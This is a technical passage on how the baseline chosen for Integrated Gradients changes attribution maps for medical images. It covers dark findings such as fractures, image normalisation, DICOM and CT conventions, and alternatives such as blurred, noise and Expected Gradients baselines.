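Margeloiu and colleagues rejected a black baseline for melanoma because a dark lesion would get almost no attribution. They trained a network to distinguish melanoma from two kinds of harmless skin growth, using 2,400 training and 897 test images from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 skin photographs. In an appendix, they accept that black is a common baseline for diabetic retinopathy but call it inappropriate for their own images because "the black color is strongly associated with melanoma".

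They published no black-baseline map, so we don't know how much credit the lesions would have lost in their network. Melanomas are also rarely pure black. Suppose a lesion pixel has a red value of 0.2, on a 0 to 1 scale, and the healthy skin next to it has 0.8. With a black baseline, the lesion pixel needs an averaged gradient four times as large to reach the same score as the skin pixel. This greatly reduces the lesion's score relative to the skin's, but the lesion may still be visible in the map. The effect also depends on the patient's skin, and the authors note that their images cover only one skin type. On dark skin, a black baseline would reduce the scores of the surrounding skin as well.

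Besides missing correct evidence, a black baseline can make a flawed network look better than it is. In some of the failures that Margeloiu and colleagues report, the maps highlight hairs or dark regions that are not relevant to the diagnosis. Their IG maps used random-noise baselines, which can give a dark hair a substantial score. A black baseline would have given dark hairs low scores and could have hidden a network's reliance on them.

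### Why zero is often grey

Margeloiu and colleagues also normalised their images with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which their network was first trained. This is routine when researchers adapt a network built for photographs, but it means that a value of zero represents the average ImageNet colour instead of black.

PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation gives the procedure for one widely used network. The software first scales each colour value to the range from 0 to 1, then subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation:

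$$z_c = \frac{v_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}, \qquad \mu = (0.485,\ 0.456,\ 0.406), \qquad \sigma = (0.229,\ 0.224,\ 0.225).$$

Here $v_c$ is the brightness in colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue) and $z_c$ is the number that enters the network. For black, $v_c = 0$ in every channel, which gives

$$z = \left(\frac{-0.485}{0.229},\ \frac{-0.456}{0.224},\ \frac{-0.406}{0.225}\right) \approx (-2.12,\ -2.04,\ -1.80).$$

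An input of zero corresponds to $v = \mu$, or about (124, 116, 104) on the scale from 0 to 255, which is a medium grey with a slight brown tint. A programmer who passes an array of zeros to IG after this step is using a grey baseline, perhaps without knowing it. The same happens if the programmer specifies no baseline, because Captum defaults to zeros.

The melanoma pixel, with a red value of 0.2, now differs from a zero baseline by 0.285 in the original brightness units, and healthy skin, at 0.8, differs by 0.315. These differences are almost equal, so most of the lesion's disadvantage is gone. Margeloiu and colleagues' objection therefore applies to a truly black baseline, not to an array of zeros in their network's input units. A zero baseline would instead suppress medium-brown areas, which many harmless moles contain.

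Normalisation doesn't distort the scores as long as the baseline is normalised too. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the difference between input and baseline larger and the gradient smaller by the same ratio, so the two changes cancel and only the baseline's colour affects the scores.

Greyscale scans do not fit this scheme exactly. Researchers commonly copy an X-ray's brightness into all three channels to feed it to a network that expects colour. After normalisation, no grey value is exactly zero in every channel. A brightness of 0.45, for example, becomes about (−0.15, −0.03, 0.20). Pixels near this shade have small difference factors in all three channels, so they get weak scores but seldom a total of exactly zero.

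Many fracture lines fall into this grey range. An X-ray adds up everything the beam crosses, and if a crack runs through only part of a bone, the beam still crosses the rest of the bone and the muscle. The line is therefore darker than the surrounding bone but far from black. The next table returns to the three-pixel fracture detector, with bone at 0.8 on both sides of the middle pixel, and treats the zero baseline as a uniform grey of 0.45.

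| Middle pixel | Model output | Its score, black baseline | Its score, grey baseline | Its score, intact-bone baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black fracture) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.45 (grey fracture) | 0.35 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 (faint fracture) | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

With the grey baseline, each bone pixel scores 0.175 in every row. A black fracture gets more than half the credit. A grey fracture gets none, and a fainter fracture counts against the diagnosis, as nearly black pixels do with a black baseline.

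Some chest X-ray software produces a similar result in a different way. The models in *TorchXRayVision* take pixel values from −1,024 (black) to 1,024 (white), a range whose origin the paper describes as "arbitrary". Zero is halfway between black and white. None of the 256 brightness levels in an 8-bit image maps exactly to zero, but the middle two, 127 and 128, become about −4 and +4, which is close enough to make their difference factors tiny.

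The library scales pixel values by the range the file format allows, rather than by the darkest and brightest pixels in each image, to avoid increasing the contrast arbitrarily. Suppose a scanner produces values up to 4,095 but stores them in a 16-bit file, and the software maps the full 16-bit range. The brightest pixel then becomes about −896, so a zero baseline would be far brighter than anything in the image.

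MRI has no fixed brightness scale, so software often normalises each scan by its own mean and standard deviation. In TorchIO, a medical imaging library, the user can calculate these statistics from the whole image or only from a masked region such as the brain. Zero then represents the average brightness of the included pixels. If 60% of a scan is background at 0 and the rest is tissue with an average of 500, the average over the whole image is 200, which is darker than most of the tissue. With a mask around the tissue, the average is 500. The shade represented by an all-zero baseline therefore depends on the mask and also varies between patients.

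### DICOM files and inverted images

Hospitals store most scans in the DICOM format, which has two opposite codings for greyscale images. DICOM's *Image Pixel Module* (2026) specifies that the lowest value should appear black in a MONOCHROME2 image and white in a MONOCHROME1 image. Viewers handle the difference automatically. Debian's *ImageDisplay.md*, a guide, tells programmers to invert the greyscale for MONOCHROME1 just before display, so that 0 becomes white and the maximum becomes black.

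Code that reads the stored numbers directly may skip this step. In a MONOCHROME1 X-ray, bone then has low values and air has high ones, so a zero baseline is white. In the three-pixel example, a white baseline gave the black fracture a high score. A team could therefore get a good map of a dark finding with an array of zeros, describe the baseline as black, and see the method fail at another hospital that stores its images with the opposite coding. Mixing the two codings in one dataset without converting them is worse, since zero would match air in some patients and dense bone in others.

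Zero does not always mean black in colour images either. DICOM permits a coding called YBR_FULL, which has one brightness channel and two colour channels. Black has a brightness of 0, but in an 8-bit image its two colour channels are 128, because the middle of their range represents no colour. Three zeros are therefore not black, and conversion software typically shows them as green. In a palette image, the stored number is an index into a table of colours, so zero can stand for any colour in the table. Most pipelines convert both kinds of image to red, green and blue before they reach a network, and a zero baseline is safe if the programmer creates it after that conversion.

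A DICOM file can declare a padding value, or a range of values, to mark pixels outside the scanned area, which contain no measurement. These pixels may therefore have a value that is neither zero nor the code for black.

### CT units and windows

CT scanners measure how strongly each point in the body weakens the X-ray beam and report the result in Hounsfield units (HU). If $\mu$ is the strength of this weakening,

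$$\mathrm{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}} .$$

Water is 0 on the Hounsfield scale and air is −1,000. If a network takes Hounsfield units as its input, a zero baseline represents a block of water that fills the whole scan, including the space around the patient, so it is neither black nor empty. Fluid gets almost no credit against this baseline, while air differs from it by 1,000 units. Many scanners also store CT values with an offset, often of 1,024, so a stored zero means −1,024 HU, or roughly air, until the software subtracts the offset.

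A screen can't show thousands of grey levels in a way that people can tell apart, so radiologists choose a window, a range of values that they want to see. Everything below the window turns black and everything above it turns white. For a window from $a$ to $b$, a pixel of $h$ units has the brightness

$$v = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{h - a}{b - a}\right)\right).$$

A common window for the brain runs from 0 to 80 HU. The values below are rounded examples, since real tissue varies.

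| Tissue | Hounsfield units | Brightness in a window of 0 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Air | −1,000 | 0 (black) |
| Fat | −100 | 0 (black) |
| Fluid around the brain | 8 | 0.10 |
| White matter | 28 | 0.35 |
| Grey matter, early stroke | 32 | 0.40 |
| Grey matter, healthy | 38 | 0.48 |
| Fresh blood | 65 | 0.81 |
| Bone | 1,000 | 1 (white) |

Air, fat and pure water are equally black in this window. If the software applies the window before the image enters the network, an air bubble inside the skull after an injury has exactly the same value as a black baseline, so it must score zero. The fluid-filled cavity left by an old stroke comes close to zero too.

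An early stroke behaves differently because it is grey. Suppose a network compares a point in the brain with the mirror-image point on the other side and outputs how much darker the first point is. With a stroke at 0.40 and healthy tissue at 0.475 (the unrounded value for 38 HU), the output is 0.075. A black baseline gives the healthy side +0.475 and the stroke −0.40. These scores sum to the output, but each is more than five times as large in magnitude, and the negative score makes the diseased side look like evidence against a stroke. A baseline of healthy tissue at both points gives the stroke the full +0.075 and the healthy side 0.

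How software scales the window can change this result. If it maps 0 to 80 HU onto −1 to 1, zero corresponds to 40 HU, close to healthy grey matter. A stroke in grey matter at 32 HU then has a value of −0.2, which differs clearly from the baseline, while the healthy tissue around it barely differs. For this one diagnosis, a zero baseline happens to resemble healthy grey matter. It would match white matter poorly, because white matter is normally well below 40 HU.

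The HU values that appear black depend on the window. A typical lung window runs from −1,350 to 150 HU, which gives air at −1,000 HU a brightness of about 0.23. The air of a pneumothorax is therefore dark grey, although it would be black in a brain window. Radiologists can also adjust the window while they read a scan, a feature that Debian's guide recommends for viewers, so an area that looks black to a doctor may not be black in the image that the network received.

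### The constant-shift experiment

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens to attribution maps when only the coding of an image changes. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in white on black, with pixels coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. The network had three layers of 1,024 units and reached 98.3% accuracy. They built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0.

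They did not retrain the second network. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $w^\top x$, and adds a constant $b$, its bias. If every image shifts by $m$, replacing $b$ with $b - w^\top m$ cancels the shift exactly:

$$w^\top (x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b .$$

The two networks therefore have the same weights, the same outputs for corresponding images and the same gradients. Any difference between their attribution maps must come from the attribution method. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give identical maps in this case, a requirement they call input invariance.

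Plain gradients passed this test, while gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline failed. IG passed when the baseline was a black image, defined as one filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. This value shifts from 0 to −1 along with the digits, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same.

The formula shows what went wrong with the zero baseline. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two networks, then $F_2(x + m) = F_1(x)$ for every image $x$, and the IG scores obey

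$$\mathrm{IG}^{F_2}(x + m;\ \text{baseline } 0) = \mathrm{IG}^{F_1}(x;\ \text{baseline } -m) .$$

With $m = -1$, the baseline on the right is an image of ones, so the second network's map with a zero baseline is the same as the first network's map with a white baseline. The shift changes the difference factor from 1 to 0 for fully white strokes and from 0 to −1 for the black background. All the credit moves from the strokes to the background, although the digit and the decision stay the same.

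Tying the baseline to the lowest pixel value does not correct for every shift. In another test, Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, again adjusting the biases to keep the predictions the same. The checkerboard appeared in the IG maps for every baseline they tried, including black. A uniform baseline can't follow a shift that differs from pixel to pixel. They also used a shift made from a hand-drawn cat to put the cat into the gradient-times-input map, although the network's prediction did not depend on it.

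Shifts like these occur in ordinary preprocessing. Subtracting an average scan from every patient's scan, for example, shifts each pixel by a different amount, so black is no longer a single number. This can be fixed by taking a black image in the original units, preprocessing it the same way as the patient's scan, and using the result as the baseline. Since $(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$, the shift cancels whether or not it is uniform.

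This makes a baseline consistent but not necessarily suitable. A black baseline makes sense for a handwritten digit under either coding, because the digit's black background is empty. On an X-ray with a black fracture line, the same baseline would pass the uniform-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues but give the fracture a score of zero under both codings.

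## Is a zero score on a dark finding an error?

IG with a black baseline gives a black fracture line a score of zero. This isn't obviously a mistake, because a defender of the method could argue that zero is the right answer to the question IG was built for.

### The case for zero

IG explains the difference between two outputs. *IG2* (2024), which presents a variant of the method, describes the question as which features cause the output on the image rather than the output on the baseline. In the three-pixel example, the fracture detector $F$ outputs 0.8 on the fractured bone (0.8, 0, 0.8) and 0 on a black baseline. The middle pixel is 0 in both images, so it can't account for the change in output. Similarly, a house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why a house burned down on Tuesday and not on Monday, because it was present on both days.

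The reply also fits the idea of a baseline, because choosing a black baseline defines black pixels as missing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* criticises black baselines but accepts that "we wouldn't want integrated gradients to highlight missing features as important".

The zero also breaks none of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues use to justify their method. The most relevant one, Sensitivity(a), covers an input and a baseline that match in every feature except one. If the model's outputs for the two are not the same, that one feature must get a score other than zero. The fractured bone and the black baseline differ in the two outer pixels but not in the middle one, so the axiom does not require a non-zero score for the fracture. If the baseline is intact bone, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), the two images differ only in the middle pixel, and the outputs are 0.8 for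 the fractured bone and 0 for the intact bone. The axiom then applies, and IG satisfies it by giving the middle pixel 0.8.

Sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for any variable on which the model's output does not depend, but it doesn't require a nonzero score for every other variable. It therefore allows the middle pixel to score zero even though $F$ depends heavily on it. The other axioms don't rule out a zero score on the fracture either. Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. Implementation invariance requires identical maps for two networks that always give identical outputs, and linearity requires the map of a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their maps. All of these hold whichever baseline the user picks.

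### What the doctor wants to know

The objection is that a doctor is asking a different question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science research finding that people explain things to each other through contrasts. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, write that people typically contrast a surprising outcome with a normal one. For a doctor looking at a broken arm, the normal outcome is an unbroken arm, so the question is why the bone is fractured rather than intact.

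On an X-ray, a black image looks more like a picture of air, so it does not represent intact bone. The patient's image differs from a picture of air mainly because it contains a bone. The scores of (0.4, 0, 0.4) reflect the presence of that bone, which the doctor already knew about.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* makes the same objection with its blood sugar example. If a patient's level were zero, which would be fatal, an all-zero baseline would give blood sugar no credit for the patient's high risk.

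Suppose that the predicted risk depends only on blood sugar, falling steadily from 1 at a level of zero to 0 at 70 mg/dL and staying at 0 above that. The patient and the zero baseline both have a risk of 1, so IG has no difference to attribute. With a normal level of 90 mg/dL as the baseline, blood sugar gets the full score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues' near-zero check would detect the bad baseline here, because the model's output on it is 1, the maximum. The problem is harder to detect in the fracture example, because $F$ responds to contrast between neighbouring pixels and a uniformly black image has none.

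I think zero is the correct answer to "why this output rather than the output on a black image?", but reading it as an answer to "why fracture rather than intact bone?" is an error. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, says that any set of reference examples corresponds to some contrastive question, and the issue is whether it is the one the analyst intended. Merrick and Taly conclude that axioms alone do not guarantee a relevant explanation.

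This misreading is easy to make because attribution maps are seldom published with the question they answer. Sundararajan and colleagues also encouraged it somewhat by suggesting that readers can ignore a baseline whose output is near zero. Ignoring the baseline is safe when interpreting the total attribution, which is 0.8 with a black, white or intact-bone baseline, but not when interpreting the fracture's share of it.

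Merrick and Taly found a similar effect in a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They examined a high-income applicant whom the model would reject, with a predicted risk of 0.28. When they used all applications as references, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When they used only accepted applications, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These zeros come from averaging over many references, not from a single matching value, but they could similarly mislead a reader into thinking that income played no part in the rejection.

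### Five criteria tested on one fracture

If the baseline determines the question, any criterion for choosing a baseline also implies a choice of question. Researchers have proposed at least five such criteria, and they give different answers for the same fractured bone.

Three papers require a neutral output on the baseline but disagree about what neutral means. Sundararajan and colleagues define it as a score near zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* places the baseline on the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of 0.5. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, defines neutral as what the model would predict with no information about the case. If one in ten X-rays shows a fracture, the neutral output is a fracture probability of about 0.1.

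The requirement that a baseline produce a near-zero output doesn't determine the fracture's score, because black, white and intact-bone baselines all meet this requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues also require the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal. A user who believes that black is empty would therefore choose a black baseline, which gives the fracture a score of 0.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* recommends a baseline on the decision boundary, as close as possible to the patient's image while still within the range of real data. A path from a distant point may cross the boundary several times and mix gradients from unrelated parts of it. The search starts at an image and repeatedly steps towards a random example of whichever class the model currently considers less likely, taking smaller steps as the probabilities approach 0.5. The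 tests used only synthetic data, including simulated brain images.

Suppose the three-pixel detector's diagnosis switches from "intact" to "fracture" at an output of 0.4. The closest image with that output is about (0.67, 0.27, 0.67), which shows a fainter line through slightly darker bone. With this baseline, the fracture pixel scores 0.27 and the two bone pixels score 0.13 in total. These scores explain why the image crossed the threshold, rather than how it differs from healthy bone.

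Hentschel's criterion concerns a group of baselines whose average output is neutral. Suppose nine in ten training images show intact bone at 0.8 and the rest show the same fracture as the patient's image. The model's average output is then 0.08. With the whole training set as the group, the fracture scores $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.72$. This example uses the plain output to keep the arithmetic short, but Hentschel recommends logits, the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities.

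A stricter version, which Hentschel calls Canonical Integrated Gradients, gives most weight to baseline images whose own output is close to neutral. A bone with a barely visible line, (0.8, 0.72, 0.8), meets this condition and also gives the fracture a score of 0.72. An almost black image, (0.08, 0, 0.08), meets it too, but gives the fracture a score of 0. Hentschel acknowledges that requiring a neutral output fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the pixels. Drawing the baselines from real images should exclude most unrealistic ones, though a badly underexposed X-ray might still be included.

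Hentschel tested this on small images of handwritten digits. The maps made with a black baseline typically shared only two or three of their five highest-scoring pixels with the canonical maps, while EG and a baseline of the average image each shared about four. In the companion paper on Shapley values, the network's output on a black image was also much further from neutral than its average output on a selected group of real images (2.13 against 0.16, on a standardised scale). The choice of baseline therefore changes maps in practice, at least for this network. However, these results are weak evidence about dark findings, because black is the empty background in the digit images.

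The remaining two criteria are based on what the baseline depicts. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing a contrast group that fits the question. For example, to explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with all essays. They worked with Shapley values, but one can choose a baseline group for IG in the same way. For the fracture, the group could be three intact bones with brightness 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The fracture scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 against them, for an average of 0.8.

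The bone pixels' combined score averages 0, although it is +0.1 against the darkest bone and −0.1 against the brightest. Merrick and Taly warn about such cancellation. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a tiny average score even though it had the largest score of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

A doctor asking the narrower question of whether a line is a fracture or a normal blood vessel channel should use channels as the contrast group. The fracture scores only 0.5 against a faint channel, (0.8, 0.5, 0.8), because the channel is already partly dark.

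*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* calls for a baseline image in which the disease is absent in a clinically plausible way and the rest stays close to the patient's own image. Here that baseline is the same bone without the crack, which gives the fracture a score of 0.8. This matches the average over the contrast group only because the example is simple. Real bones differ in shape and position, so comparing a patient with other people can spread scores over ordinary anatomy.

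| Criterion | Baseline used here | Fracture's score | Both bone pixels | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero output and no signal | Black | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Closest point on the decision boundary | Fainter fracture | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Neutral average output | Nine intact bones to one fractured | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Chosen contrast group | Three intact bones | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Clinically plausible absence | The same bone, intact | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

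The criteria can even give scores with opposite signs. Suppose the fracture is fainter, with a middle pixel of 0.45. The output is then 0.35, just below the threshold, and the model misses the fracture. The fracture line scores +0.35 against intact bone, but −0.03 against the closest image on the decision boundary, which has a slightly darker line. The two scores are compatible because the line raised the output, but not enough to reach the threshold, and a developer investigating the missed fracture might want both.

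### When the model really does ignore the fracture

A low score on the fracture can be accurate. We have assumed so far that the model uses the fracture, but it may reach the right diagnosis from something else in the image. A good map should then leave the fracture blank, even if this looks wrong to a doctor.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. Expert labels don't solve this, since an explanation must also be accurate when the model is wrong. They were writing about language models, but the argument applies equally to a doctor's outline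 of a fracture, which records where the evidence is and not whether the network used it.

An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about how a model works. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on proxies for faithfulness because they can't observe a model's decision process directly.

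A black baseline makes it impossible to tell an unfair blank from an accurate one. Compare $F$ with a useless detector that ignores the middle pixel and responds only to bright bone:

$$H(x) = \frac{x_1 + x_3}{2} .$$

| | $F$, which uses the fracture | $H$, which ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Output on fractured bone | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output on intact bone | 0 | 0.8 |
| Scores with a black baseline | (0.4, 0, 0.4) | (0.4, 0, 0.4) |
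| Scores with an intact-bone baseline | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The black-baseline maps are identical, and both models pass the completeness and near-zero checks. Every image on the path from black has a black middle pixel, and $F$ and $H$ give the same output on such images. The gradient for the middle pixel is −1 for $F$ and 0 for $H$, but IG multiplies both by zero. With an intact-bone baseline, the path includes images on which the two models disagree, so the maps differ.

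The zero is faithful for $H$, and Sensitivity(b) guarantees it with any baseline, but for $F$ it results from choosing black. A developer who assumed that a blank line meant the model ignored the finding might discard $F$, a sound model, while one who had learned to expect blank lines from black baselines might excuse $H$. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms partly because the experiments they considered could not distinguish errors in the model from errors in the attribution method. A black baseline reintroduces much the same ambiguity for dark findings.

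Using intact bone as the baseline can also miss pixels that affect the output. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* proves that with an ideal healthy version as the baseline, every pixel it shares with the patient's image scores zero. The paper presents this as an advantage because it keeps healthy tissue out of the map, but it would also hide a shortcut based on those shared pixels. Suppose a hospital puts a bright marker in the corner of its emergency X-rays, and a network outputs $\tfrac12 F(x) + 0.4m$, where $m$ is 1 if the marker is present and 0 otherwise. On a fractured bone with a marker, the output is 0.8.

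With a black baseline, the marker scores 0.4, the bone 0.4 and the fracture 0. If the baseline is the same X-ray with the bone intact and the marker still in place, the fracture scores 0.4 and everything else scores 0. That map would exactly match a doctor's outline of the fracture, although half of the output came from the marker. The only sign of this problem would be the network's output on the healthy image, which is 0.4 when it should be close to 0.

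## Do white, blurred, random or averaged baselines solve the problem?

All the usual replacements for a black baseline give a black fracture some credit, but all but one suppress some other kind of pixel. The exception, the most distant image, can instead flip the sign of a mid-grey pixel's score. The table applies these replacements to the three-pixel detector and the fractured bone (0.8, 0, 0.8), for which a black baseline gives (0.40, 0, 0.40).

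| Baseline | How it is built | Scores | Pixels that lose credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Every pixel is 1 | (−0.10, 1.00, −0.10) | White |
| Black and white | Average of the two maps | (0.15, 0.50, 0.15) | Mid-grey |
| Most distant image | Each pixel is 0 or 1, whichever is further away | (0.18, 0.44, 0.18) | None, but signs can flip at mid-grey |
| Full blur | Every pixel is the image's average, 0.533 | (0.13, 0.53, 0.13) | Similar to their surroundings |
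| Uniform noise | Many images of random values from 0 to 1 | (0.12, 0.41, 0.12) | Mid-grey |
| Gaussian noise | Many noisy copies of the image (standard deviation 0.2) | (0.03, 0.16, 0.03) | All but very dark or bright ones |
| Training mean, or EG | Nine intact bones and one fractured | (0, 0.72, 0) | Typical for their position |
| Healthy samples | Intact bones only | (0, 0.80, 0) | Normal for their position |

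### White, and black combined with white

With a white baseline, the difference factor is largest for black pixels and zero for white ones. The attribution map for a chest X-ray network could then be useful for a pneumothorax, where the air appears dark, but poor for an effusion, where the fluid appears white.

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) therefore combined black and white baselines in *XRAI*. On a photograph of a black beetle, IG with a black baseline credited the bright background and left the middle of the beetle blank. With both baselines, the map included dark and bright pixels. A pixel of brightness $x$ is $x$ away from black and $1 - x$ away from white, so the two distances always add up to 1. They concluded that "all pixels get an equal chance of contributing".

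That is true of the sizes of the difference factors but not of the factors themselves, which have opposite signs. If a pixel's averaged gradient $g$ is the same on both paths, its average score is

$$\tfrac12\big[x\,g + (x - 1)\,g\big] = \big(x - \tfrac12\big)\,g ,$$

which is exactly its score with a mid-grey baseline. A fracture pixel of 0.5 gets −0.5 from black and +0.5 from white, and the average is 0. In a deep network the two gradients usually differ, so the cancellation is rarely perfect, but mid-grey pixels remain at a disadvantage. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation. However, the scores then no longer satisfy completeness, and the map no longer separates evidence for the diagnosis from evidence against it.

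XRAI then groups pixels into regions and ranks the regions by total score per unit of area. It widens each region by five pixels so that both sides of an edge fall inside. This helps with thin fractures whatever the baseline, because a region that covers all three pixels of the example totals 0.8 with black, white or both. It doesn't help in the middle of a wide dark area, where every pixel in a region can score zero.

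### The most distant image

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a baseline in which every pixel is as far as possible from its value in the patient's image, so every difference factor is at least half the brightness range. For the fractured bone, this baseline is (0, 1, 0).

However, this baseline is a crude negative of the patient's image, so it contains a lot of information about that image and can hardly represent missing information. It can also give nearly identical pixels scores of opposite sign. A fracture pixel of 0.49 has a baseline of 1 and gets a positive score from the detector, while one of 0.51 has a baseline of 0 and gets a negative score. Many real fracture lines are grey, so noise alone could flip the sign of the score from pixel to pixel along the line.

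### Blurred baselines

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The difference factor is then the pixel's contrast with its surroundings, which radiologists often look for too.

A blurred baseline suits a thin fracture well. Suppose a black line three pixels wide crosses a broad area of bone at 0.8, and the blur is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the setting that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used in its tests. At the centre of the line, the black pixels make up about 6% of the weighted average, so the baseline there is about 0.75, close to the value of the surrounding bone.

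The same blur changes a wide pneumothorax very little. The centre of a black strip 200 pixels wide is five standard deviations from the nearest edge, so it stays black in the baseline and gets zero attribution. If the tissue outside has an intensity of 0.8, the baseline is still only about 0.13 at 20 pixels inside the edge. The map would show the rim of the air pocket and the thin bright line at the edge of the lung, much as it would with a black baseline. A stronger blur brightens more of the dark area but also mixes the lung with the rest of the chest, making the baseline nearly uniform grey.

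Blurring also removes the fine vessels from healthy lung, so a blurred baseline lacks the very feature whose absence helps to reveal a pneumothorax.

Blur IG, a related method, replaces the straight path with one on which the image gradually sharpens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that Blur IG's maps of photographs tended to follow the outlines of objects.

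### Random noise

A uniform noise baseline gives every pixel a random value between black and white. Any single draw can still match the image in places, and the scores depend heavily on the draw. The fracture pixel in the example scores 0.05 with a baseline of (0.3, 0.05, 0.9) but 0.65 with (0.3, 0.9, 0.9). Kapishnikov and colleagues rejected random baselines because the map changes from run to run and can contain patterns that come from the noise.

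Averaging over many draws fixes the instability. The average scores for the fractured bone are (0.12, 0.41, 0.12), which add up to 0.65 rather than 0.8 because the detector's mean output on noise is about 0.15. Noise isn't neutral for this detector because it responds to contrast, and in half of all draws the middle pixel is darker than the average of its neighbours, which it scores as a fracture.

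Gaussian noise baselines are noisy copies of the patient's own image, with values kept inside the valid range. A grey pixel's baseline is therefore brighter than the pixel about as often as it is darker. If the gradient is the same in both cases, the scores cancel, and a fracture pixel with a value of 0.45 gets a score close to zero. A black pixel's scores don't cancel this way because noise can only make it brighter, but with a standard deviation of 0.2 it still scores just 0.16. The model's output on the noisy copies is also high, averaging 0.58, so there is little difference to explain. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that this procedure is similar to the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the image. The main differences are that SmoothGrad multiplies by the whole noisy pixel value instead of just the noise, and that it takes no gradients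 along the path.

### The training mean and Expected Gradients

The mean of the training images can be a single average colour or a separate average for each pixel position. A single colour has the same weakness as any other constant baseline. Sarpong and Commey add that a mean can be quite unlike any individual example. For ImageNet, the mean is a uniform grey image.

Averaging each position across scans makes more sense when all the scans line up. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* fitted every brain scan to a common template before using the average scan of cognitively normal people as the baseline. On this type of MRI, lost tissue leaves dark fluid where the average scan has brighter tissue, so shrinkage can receive attribution. Although these scans lined up better than most X-rays do, the alignment only shifted, rotated, scaled and sheared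 each brain as a whole, so small folds didn't coincide exactly. Part of the difference from the average must therefore be ordinary anatomical variation.

EG uses the training images one at a time instead of merging them. If $D$ is a set of $N$ images and $\mathrm{IG}_i(x;\ x')$ is the pixel's IG score with baseline $x'$, the EG score is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x' \in D} \mathrm{IG}_i(x;\ x') .$$

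In practice, the software draws a random baseline and a random position on the path from it to the image, computes one gradient, and repeats this a few hundred times. The scores sum to the output on the patient's image minus the average output on the baselines, but they need more samples than IG scores to converge. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which introduced EG, argues that averaging over a dataset removes every constant baseline's blind spot for its own colour.

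EG removes the exact zeros, unless a pixel is black in every training image too. It still favours unusual pixel values, though. If a pixel's averaged gradient $g$ is the same for every baseline, its score is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \big(x_i - \bar{x}_i\big)\, g ,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value at that position. A pixel of typical brightness gets little or nothing. This matters for a pneumothorax because lungs are normally dark. Suppose the average brightness at some point in the lung is 0.25, the air of a pneumothorax is 0.10, and the fluid of an effusion is 0.80. With gradients of the same size, the pneumothorax pixel gets about a quarter of the effusion pixel's score (0.15 against 0.55). EG would show the air, but faintly.

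EG can also give too much credit to irrelevant background. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) reports that this often happens in photographs. On an X-ray, a black baseline keeps the air beside the patient out of the map. EG instead uses other patients' images as baselines. Those patients may be larger or lie in a different position, so EG can compare some of that air with tissue, and any stray gradient there then appears in the map.

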